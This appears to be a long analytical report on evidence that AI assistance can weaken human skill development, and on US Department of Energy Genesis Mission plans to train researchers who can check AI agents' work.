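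Supervisors who see only AI-assisted work can easily misjudge their students. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This may be because weaker solvers asked for help more often. But the AI users' scores with help also overstated their later scores without it, by an average of 0.22 items per minute, while the others later did slightly better than their earlier scores suggested.

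### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested skills close to those a checker needs. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library, but not writing code.

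According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the group without AI 67 per cent. The paper gives the gap as 17 per cent but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest gap was in debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

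A gap of this size would matter for review. Two reviewers who each independently find 67 per cent of faults miss about 11 per cent between them, while two who each find 50 per cent miss 25 per cent. A moderate loss of skill could therefore more than double the errors that get through, although quiz marks may not translate into faults found in this way.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant:

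| Use of AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

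The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as those who worked without AI. The other twelve averaged 33 per cent. Asking for explanations may have preserved learning, but people chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. To tell which, researchers would have to assign people to particular ways of using AI. The people who relied on AI to find faults learned least, but there were only four, and they may already have been struggling.

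Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had coded for at least seven years. The trial is therefore also relevant to experienced scientists who retrain in a neighbouring specialty. The quiz came immediately after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because users of agents need to spend less time working out what to ask.

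### Pupils practising mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, that tested whether the design of the AI matters. The trial covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning, or practised without AI.

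GPT Base raised practice grades by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. When pupils later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

If pupils without AI scored 40 out of 100 both in practice and afterwards, GPT Base users would score 59 in practice and 33 afterwards, and GPT Tutor users would score 91 in practice and about 40 afterwards. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think GPT Tutor had more than doubled its users' knowledge. The trial is good evidence that careful design can prevent harm, but it doesn't show that pupils learned more from an AI tutor than from ordinary practice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

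AI may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by submitting the AI's answers. Suppose a tenth of people can't do fractions and the rest solve 80 per cent of the problems. After the exclusions, the group without AI would score 80 per cent and the AI group 72 per cent, even if AI had no effect on anyone. They found similar results for reading in the same series of experiments, so the flaw may not explain the whole difference.

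Studies of ordinary use over longer periods have found similar results. A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, cited by Trattner, covers 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. It estimates that after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used nearly three years of data from a commercial mathematics platform and found that pupils spent less time on problems and learned less. Neither study controlled who used AI, so both are weaker evidence of cause than the Turkish trial, but they suggest that the problem could last beyond a few lessons.

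### Doctors before and after AI

People who already have a skill may lose it when AI takes over part of the work. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

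The doctors may have become less attentive, but the second group of patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres introduced AI in late 2021, so the study also compared autumn with winter. The fall in detection persisted after statistical adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. A comparison with similar centres that hadn't introduced AI would have shown whether detection fell there too.

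A later Norwegian study found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
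|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in the less experienced doctors' detection rate between the phase before AI and the last phase. The unadjusted figures wrongly suggest that the group learned from AI and kept more than half of its gain. Three of these doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. This change in who did the work would have raised the group's rate to 35.8 per cent even if every doctor had kept exactly the same detection rate as before AI.

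The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible. A fall from 28 to 24 per cent among experienced doctors would be within both studies' margins of error, although the studies counted slightly different growths. Pedersen and colleagues also had no comparison group that never used AI. Neither study shows how well the same doctors would spot a fault in a scientific argument, a task that depends less on quick visual recognition.

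### Evidence that AI can help

Doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI may later do better unaided than doctors who learned without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who hadn't, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend about a minute longer looking, though the times were missing for 38 per cent of patients. Frequent alerts may have taught them to examine the colon more carefully.

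The study includes 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and doctors differ a great deal. Before the seven less experienced doctors in Norway had used AI in the study, their rates varied so much that about half of the possible ways to pick two groups of three from them give a gap of at least 5.2 percentage points between the groups. This somewhat exaggerates the role of chance in the Polish comparison, because each Norwegian doctor's rate comes from only about 100 colonoscopies. Even so, three doctors per group are too few to show that AI training caused the improvement.

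Beginners have also learned programming with AI without apparent harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), learners with an AI code generator did much better at writing code during training than learners without one. They did as well as the others when tested without it, and slightly better a week later, though that difference could be chance. Both groups had to modify code by hand during training, which may have protected the AI users' learning. This wasn't tested, because no group used AI without the manual work.

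### Learning to check by checking

People may learn to direct and check AI by practising. A student who does five analyses a year by hand might be able to check 100 done by agents. If a tenth of those contain an instructive fault, the student would meet ten such faults a year. But a student who notices three and never hears about the other seven may learn to regard faulty work as sound. Students therefore need someone who knows where the faults are, which takes up experts' time unless teachers can plant faults in advance.

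In the Boston University essay, a biostatistician calls reviewing AI's output the most important skill for using it professionally. The biostatistician found that an AI had made up its own approach instead of correctly applying established methods, and it took someone with years of experience in statistics and coding to notice. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that practice at checking can't fully replace experience of doing the work. The biostatistician wants students to keep getting hands-on experience of project design and statistical reasoning, without having to produce every result by hand.

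Supporters of AI-based training can reasonably object that unaided tests penalise people for lacking skills they may never need. This objection is stronger against a school mathematics exam than against Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which left out code-writing and tested skills people need to supervise AI. For researchers, a planted-error test like the one proposed for surveys would be fairer if both groups could use their normal tools.

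### Agent-free periods in graduate training

Google DeepMind suggests that graduate training in science may need structured periods of work without AI agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. It cites no trial of this idea, and no published study appears to have tested it with graduate students. The experiments with programmers and pupils give the idea some indirect support, since those who practised without AI often did better unaided. But the practice in those experiments lasted only an hour or a few lessons, so they can't show how many weeks without agents a doctorate should include.

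Students could do some of their work without agents and lose only a modest amount of time. Suppose a student works 1,600 hours a year and spends a tenth of them, 160 hours, without agents. If agents would have made that work 1.2 times as fast, the student loses 27 hours a year. If agents would have made it three times as fast, the student loses 107 hours.

Enforcing the rule may be harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, after stricter warnings, about a quarter did. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. Universities could supervise written exercises in a room without internet access, but they couldn't easily supervise six months of data analysis that way.

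An alternative is to let students practise as they like and test them without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site that didn't enforce limits on AI. A style of practice that the study associates with AI was linked to slower progress among most users, but not among those who had reached two major contests that prohibit AI. The study suggests that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than to avoid it. But the best programmers may learn well however they practise, so the pattern doesn't show that the contests improve skill.

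### What nobody has measured in researchers

Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a mid-2025 survey of 3,785 doctoral students in science, engineering and medicine. Of these students, 53 per cent said they used AI for their research daily or weekly. The largest group, 44 per cent, were fairly comfortable using it to follow and summarise the literature but much less comfortable using it to write papers, analyse data or design experiments. If students act on these preferences, many still practise the tasks that probably teach the most judgement. But the students chose to take part, and the survey measured their comfort with AI, not how they divided the work or what they learned.

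*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence is so limited. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Usage data cover far more people but mostly show them using skills they already have.

No study has measured how well researchers judge results years after an AI-assisted doctorate. It is too early for one, because a student who began a six-year doctorate in autumn 2023 won't finish until 2029. Universities could start sooner by testing how well each year's graduates find faults planted in similar papers. But if scores fell, the cause might be changes in admissions, funding or supervision, a weakness this test would share with the Polish colonoscopy study.

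Randomly assigning doctoral students to different kinds of training would give a clearer answer. A trial would need about 29 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, and about 175 in each group for an effect two fifths as large. If a quarter of the group assigned to train without agents used them anyway, the measured effect would shrink by about a quarter. The trial for the smaller effect would then need about 310 students in each group, so several universities would probably have to take part.

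## Records of programmes that train researchers to work with AI

Governments and charities are training researchers to work with AI before trials have shown which kind of training builds judgement. The most ambitious plan is part of the Genesis Mission, a US initiative led by the Department of Energy. The mission connects the department's national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data with AI systems, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. The department says the country will have to train 100,000 scientists and engineers in that time.

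### The figure of 100,000

The DOE Office of Science's *Department of Energy Seeks Input on Advancing AI for Science and Engineering* (2026) announced the target in January 2026 without showing how the department had arrived at the number. A month earlier, Darío Gil, the under secretary who heads the mission, had described the mission to Congress without mentioning the number (*Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, 2025). By March he was listing the target alongside error-free quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission*. The target seems to be an ambition rather than an estimate of need.

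For comparison, 100,000 experts who each spent 160 hours a year reviewing could check 400,000 results a year under the assumptions of the worked case. Whether that is enough depends on how many results the mission produces and how many of today's experts retire. The department has given no estimate of either.

The Department of Energy has also loosened its description of who counts. It now refers to 100,000 "science and technology professionals", which could include a technician who keeps a robotic laboratory running or a curator who prepares datasets. Research needs both, but people in these jobs may not be able to tell whether a result is right. If half of the 100,000 had such jobs, the group could check only 200,000 results a year.

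### Dual competency

The training is supposed to give people "dual competency", meaning skill in both AI and a scientific or engineering discipline. The department hasn't set a standard for either skill, so a chemist who can use an agent to search the literature could claim dual competency, and so could a chemist who can find the fault in an agent's analysis.

Some of the universities and companies the department consulted wanted to add a third competency, which they called human-AI teaming. It includes knowing when AI output is reliable and keeping one's own judgement independent of it. This is much closer to what verification requires, because someone could know a lot of chemistry and machine learning and still accept an agent's answers too readily.

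New degrees and short courses can both teach competence in two subjects, but they affect the supply of experts differently. A degree produces a graduate who may become an expert after years of further experience. It also has to fit both subjects into the time usually spent on one. Ericsson, the telecoms company, warned the department that cutting the course load could leave students weak in one subject or both.

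A short course could make a working scientist better at checking AI's work within weeks, though it would not add anyone to the discipline. Suppose an expert who finds half of the faults takes an 80-hour course and then finds 71 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a fault, a journal would need two such reviewers instead of four. The expert's 160 hours of reviewing a year would then cover twice as many papers, and the time saved would equal the 80 hours of the course after about six months. No trial has shown that a course can do this, but a trial would cost little compared with a new degree.

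The department's plans mostly concern students, from undergraduates to postdocs. But Gil says the department already has 40,000 scientists and engineers. If a short course counted towards the target, the department could reach 40 per cent of it without training anyone new to science.

### What universities offered

In January the department also asked universities, companies and charities how to reach the target. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), published in July, reprints the questions and summarises more than 270 responses. One question was how many bachelor's and master's students each institution could train. Most offered to train 500 a year or fewer, while 14 offered 1,000 or more.

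Training 100,000 people in ten years means training 10,000 a year, or 500 at each of 20 institutions. The 14 largest offers would be enough by themselves, but the largest of these were for on-demand courses and cloud platforms, which can admit almost any number of people because they need so little of anyone's time. The numbers offered may also refer to different things. If an institution's 500 students were everyone enrolled in a four-year degree, only 125 would graduate each year, and the country would need 80 such institutions.

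Offers that include personal supervision cover far fewer people. A&I Solutions, a company that proposed mentoring students on placements, said it could take 10 to 20 a year. Mentoring 10,000 a year would take 500 to 1,000 such companies.

The University of Arizona and Georgia Tech argued that the limit on training is the number of mentors and placements, and that adding classroom seats or courses won't remove it. In their summary of another question, the department's staff also wrote that placements may be the bottleneck, though this isn't a count of how many respondents agreed. Georgia Tech and others, including Coursera and the cloud-computing company Rescale, said the country lacks a shared system for delivering courses and recording who has passed them.

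Both sides have something to gain, since universities want money for placements and the two companies sell online courses or computing. But their arguments apply to different kinds of training. A shared platform could bring a statistics course to 100,000 people, but it would do much less to give each of them an experienced researcher who notices when they trust a bad control.

### How the department read the responses

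The responses came to more than 1,100 pages. Staff summarised them using AI tools and their own editorial judgement, and described the result as a fast analysis for the department's leaders. Two programme managers read the answers to each of two questions and sorted them with text-matching software. The department doesn't report checking a sample of the AI summaries against the originals.

The staff had time to read everything. At three minutes a page, 1,100 pages take 55 hours, or less than four hours each if divided among the team of 15. In the published analysis, the answers about training doctoral students and postdocs mistakenly appear under the wording of a different question. A person could easily have made that mistake, and it does little harm, but a careful final reading would have caught it.

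Even a good reading of the responses couldn't have made up for the missing ones. No community college responded directly, so everything the department learned about them came from other institutions.

### The hours mentors would need

A mentored placement takes time from people who could otherwise check results. If each learner does one 12-week placement and needs five hours a week from an experienced researcher, that is 60 hours per learner, or 600,000 hours a year for 10,000 learners. In the worked case, this would use all the reviewing time of 3,750 experts, enough to check 15,000 results.

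The Department of Energy probably couldn't supply all of these mentors from its own staff. If all 40,000 scientists and engineers shared the mentoring, each would do only 15 hours. But if only a quarter of them had enough experience, the right specialty and an employer who allowed them the time, each of those would have to take one learner every year. University and industry mentors could help, but many of them are already refereeing papers or supervising students.

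Mentoring takes up experts' checking time now, and whether the field recovers that time depends on how many learners become expert reviewers. If one in ten becomes an expert who reviews for 160 hours a year, the field will have spent 600 mentoring hours on each new expert, who will need almost four years of reviewing to make up for them. If half do, it will take each new expert nine months. In either case, the field gains checking time only after the learners have finished their training and gained some experience.

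Several proposals would increase the demand for mentors. The University of Virginia suggested that every doctoral student have one adviser in the discipline and another in AI. Innodata, a data company, proposed three advisers, one each from the university's faculty, a national laboratory and industry. Students would benefit from advisers who notice different faults, but three advisers who each spend an hour a week with a student use three times as many expert hours as one.

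OpenTeams and Purdue University suggested training the trainers instead. If 100 people each taught ten others, and each new group did the same, the third round would reach 100,000 people. This could work well for a fixed body of knowledge, such as how to keep records that let someone rerun an analysis. It is riskier for judgement, because most of the teachers in the third round would have been learners in the second.

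A better way to ease the conflict may be to make checking part of the placement. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign proposed giving students defined responsibilities in active projects. A student could check an agent's analysis first, and the mentor could then check it and go through what the student had missed. If 20 of the 60 mentoring hours were spent on results that an expert had to check anyway, the extra time needed for mentoring would fall by a third. The mentor would still have to do a full check, because otherwise no expert would have reviewed the result.

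### The first 100 fellows

On 8 October 2026 the Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission's first doctoral programme. *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes a pilot for about 100 students, who will spend four years in the programme and do two research placements, one at a national laboratory or similar facility and one in industry. The dual competency is the same as in January, except that the department now writes "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

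The DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026) budgets up to $100 million for five projects at $20 million each, so each project would train about 20 fellows. Only $20 million of the total is for the first year, and the rest depends on Congress.

That comes to $1 million per fellow, or $250,000 a year. Some of it will presumably pay for designing the programmes, so later cohorts could cost less. At the same rate, training 100,000 people would cost $100 billion. Spread over ten years, that is about 1 per cent of annual US spending on research and development. The US could afford this, but so far the department has planned doctoral places for only 0.1 per cent of its target.

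The fellows will also finish their training late. Universities have until 12 January 2027 to apply, so the first students are unlikely to start before that autumn. They would finish in 2031 and have five years' experience in 2036, when the ten-year target falls due. The fellowships are open only to domestic students, which excludes most people who now earn American doctorates in computer science.

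A four-year doctorate leaves less time for the discipline than a six-year one. A student who works 1,600 hours a year and spends a fifth of them learning about AI has 5,120 hours for the discipline over four years, a little over half of the 9,600 hours in a six-year doctorate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the department that science doctorates are too slow and too narrow. British students commonly finish in about four years. Shorter doctorates can clearly produce good scientists, but it is less clear that they can do so when students must also learn a second subject.

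The department seems aware of the difficulty. It held an online meeting on 24 September, two weeks before the announcement. In the DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot Program Virtual Town Hall Registration*, it asked universities how they would balance depth in AI against depth in the discipline, and what to do about students who need more than four years.

### Older and foreign programmes

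The Department of Energy has run a similar programme, the Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, for decades and has now selected its 36th class. The fellowship supports doctoral students for up to four years. They take courses in a science or engineering subject, computer science and mathematics, and spend three months at one of 22 approved sites. The programme's graduates learned to combine a science with computing long before AI agents existed, so studying them could show how well such training lasts.

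The Pentagon's SMART scholarship programme is larger. Students receive tuition and a stipend, and in return work as civilians for the defence department. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission* reports that the programme has awarded more than 6,500 scholarships since 2006 and took on more than 750 people this year, its largest intake. The Genesis target requires about 13 times this year's intake every year. A service requirement could help regulators and public laboratories that can't match AI companies' pay. The University of Maine suggested a similar arrangement for Genesis.

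The UK's main public research funder opened 16 doctoral training centres in AI in 2019. The centres planned to train about 1,000 students in four-year programmes, with £100 million of public money and further contributions from universities and companies. That is about £100,000 of public money per student, far less than in the Genesis pilot, though the two budgets don't cover the same things. Students at these centres train in groups and can learn partly from one another, which may save their supervisors some time.

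The AI in Science fellowships, now run by the charity Schmidt Sciences, are for people with a doctorate in science or engineering. The programme launched in 2022 with a plan to support about 160 postdocs a year for six years at a cost of $148 million, or about $154,000 per postdoc per year. Because the fellows already know their discipline, training them may be a faster way to add people who can check AI's work than training new doctoral students.

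The EU's main doctoral networks, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie networks, cover all subjects and let students spend up to a third of their time with partner organisations. They could provide the kind of placements the Genesis respondents wanted, but they don't guarantee any training in AI. A network such as China's Yau alliance can help an editor find the right specialist, but joining one doesn't teach a scientist how to check work.

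### Giving researchers access

OpenAI has offered free use of its models to 100,000 researchers, the same number as the Genesis target. Access affects the staffing estimate differently from training because it can add to the number of results that need checking. If the free models let each researcher produce one extra result a year, and each result needed two 20-hour reviews, checking them would take 4 million hours a year, or the reviewing time of 25,000 experts. Some researchers would also use the models to check work, which would reduce the load, but they would have to learn when to trust the models' checks.

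The Genesis Mission has so far put more money into systems than into students. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, including $30 million for a group building scientific AI models and $40 million for a service to distribute models and data. The $320 million is 16 times the first year's funding for the fellowships. This comparison somewhat understates the money for training, because research grants also pay for students and postdocs, who learn on the job.

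When the department asked respondents what it could offer besides money, 45 per cent of the entries it sorted were about infrastructure, such as data, instruments and supercomputers, and 9.7 per cent were about mentors or expertise. This doesn't contradict the claim that mentors are scarce, because universities have mentors of their own but most don't have facilities such as a neutron source.

### What the programmes measure

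None of these programmes appears to have published a measurement of how well its graduates check AI's work. SMART reports that 91 per cent of its participants complete the programme. That is a good rate, but a participant could finish the degree and the required service without having to find an error in an agent's analysis.

The measures for Genesis as a whole also leave out people's skill. Zhang reports that Gil's measures were computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and scientists' adoption of the models. All four could improve while scientists got worse at checking the models' results. Adoption, for instance, would rise if scientists began accepting those results without reading them.

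The responses don't suggest much demand for testing either. In the answers about attracting undergraduates, 77 per cent called for hands-on research and 9 per cent mentioned assessments of competence. These percentages are hard to interpret because the analysis counts 950 responses from 230 submissions. Some respondents wanted each student to publish a portfolio of research, but employers may learn little about a student's judgement from a portfolio if agents did much of the work.

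The pilot could still collect better evidence. At the September meeting, the department asked what besides time to degree and employment would show success, and what data to collect during and after the doctorate. The pilot could give fellows one set of papers with planted errors when they start and another when they finish, and give the same papers to 100 similar students outside the programme. A comparison of that size would have a good chance of detecting an effect a little over half as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found in programmers.

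Universities could make the comparison fair by choosing among equally qualified applicants by lottery. The fellows would be spread over only five projects, so one unusually good or bad project could still distort the result. The department could get weaker evidence sooner by giving the test to graduates of its Computational Science Graduate Fellowship and to unsuccessful applicants who earned doctorates elsewhere. The fellowship presumably chose the stronger candidates, so the comparison would have to allow for differences that existed before the training.

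### Skills that outlast the tools

A student who began a four-year doctorate in September 2022 started before ChatGPT was released and finished in the year when agents began running whole research projects. Nobody in 2022 could have taught that student to use the tools of 2026. The Genesis fellows will probably face the same problem, yet only about 2 per cent of the responses on attracting undergraduates mentioned that courses will have to change as AI changes.

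Skill with a particular tool is likely to lose its value quickly. Knowledge of statistics and experimental design plausibly lasts longer, because inadequate controls and mislabelled data ruined studies long before AI and can still ruin them when an AI agent does the work. For example, if tool skill lost half its value each year and this knowledge lost 5 per cent, the skill would keep 6 per cent of its value after four years and the knowledge would keep 81 per cent. These rates are assumptions.

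The proposals to the department cover both specific tools and skills that are likely to outlast them. The University of Central Florida wants students to be fluent in tools such as MLflow, which records experiments and versions of models. Students need a tool of this kind, but the habit of keeping complete records will probably outlast any particular one. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory wants students to learn to write scientific code that others can rerun. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign would teach why AI methods work, along with the history and philosophy of science. Knowing why a method works helps students predict where it and later versions of it will fail.

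Even knowledge of a discipline could lose value if AI systems learn to catch the errors that specialists catch now. Programmes can't rule that out, but they can avoid using scarce mentoring time to teach what will soon be obsolete. A student could learn the current tools in a short online course just before each placement, then use the time with a mentor to work through faulty results.
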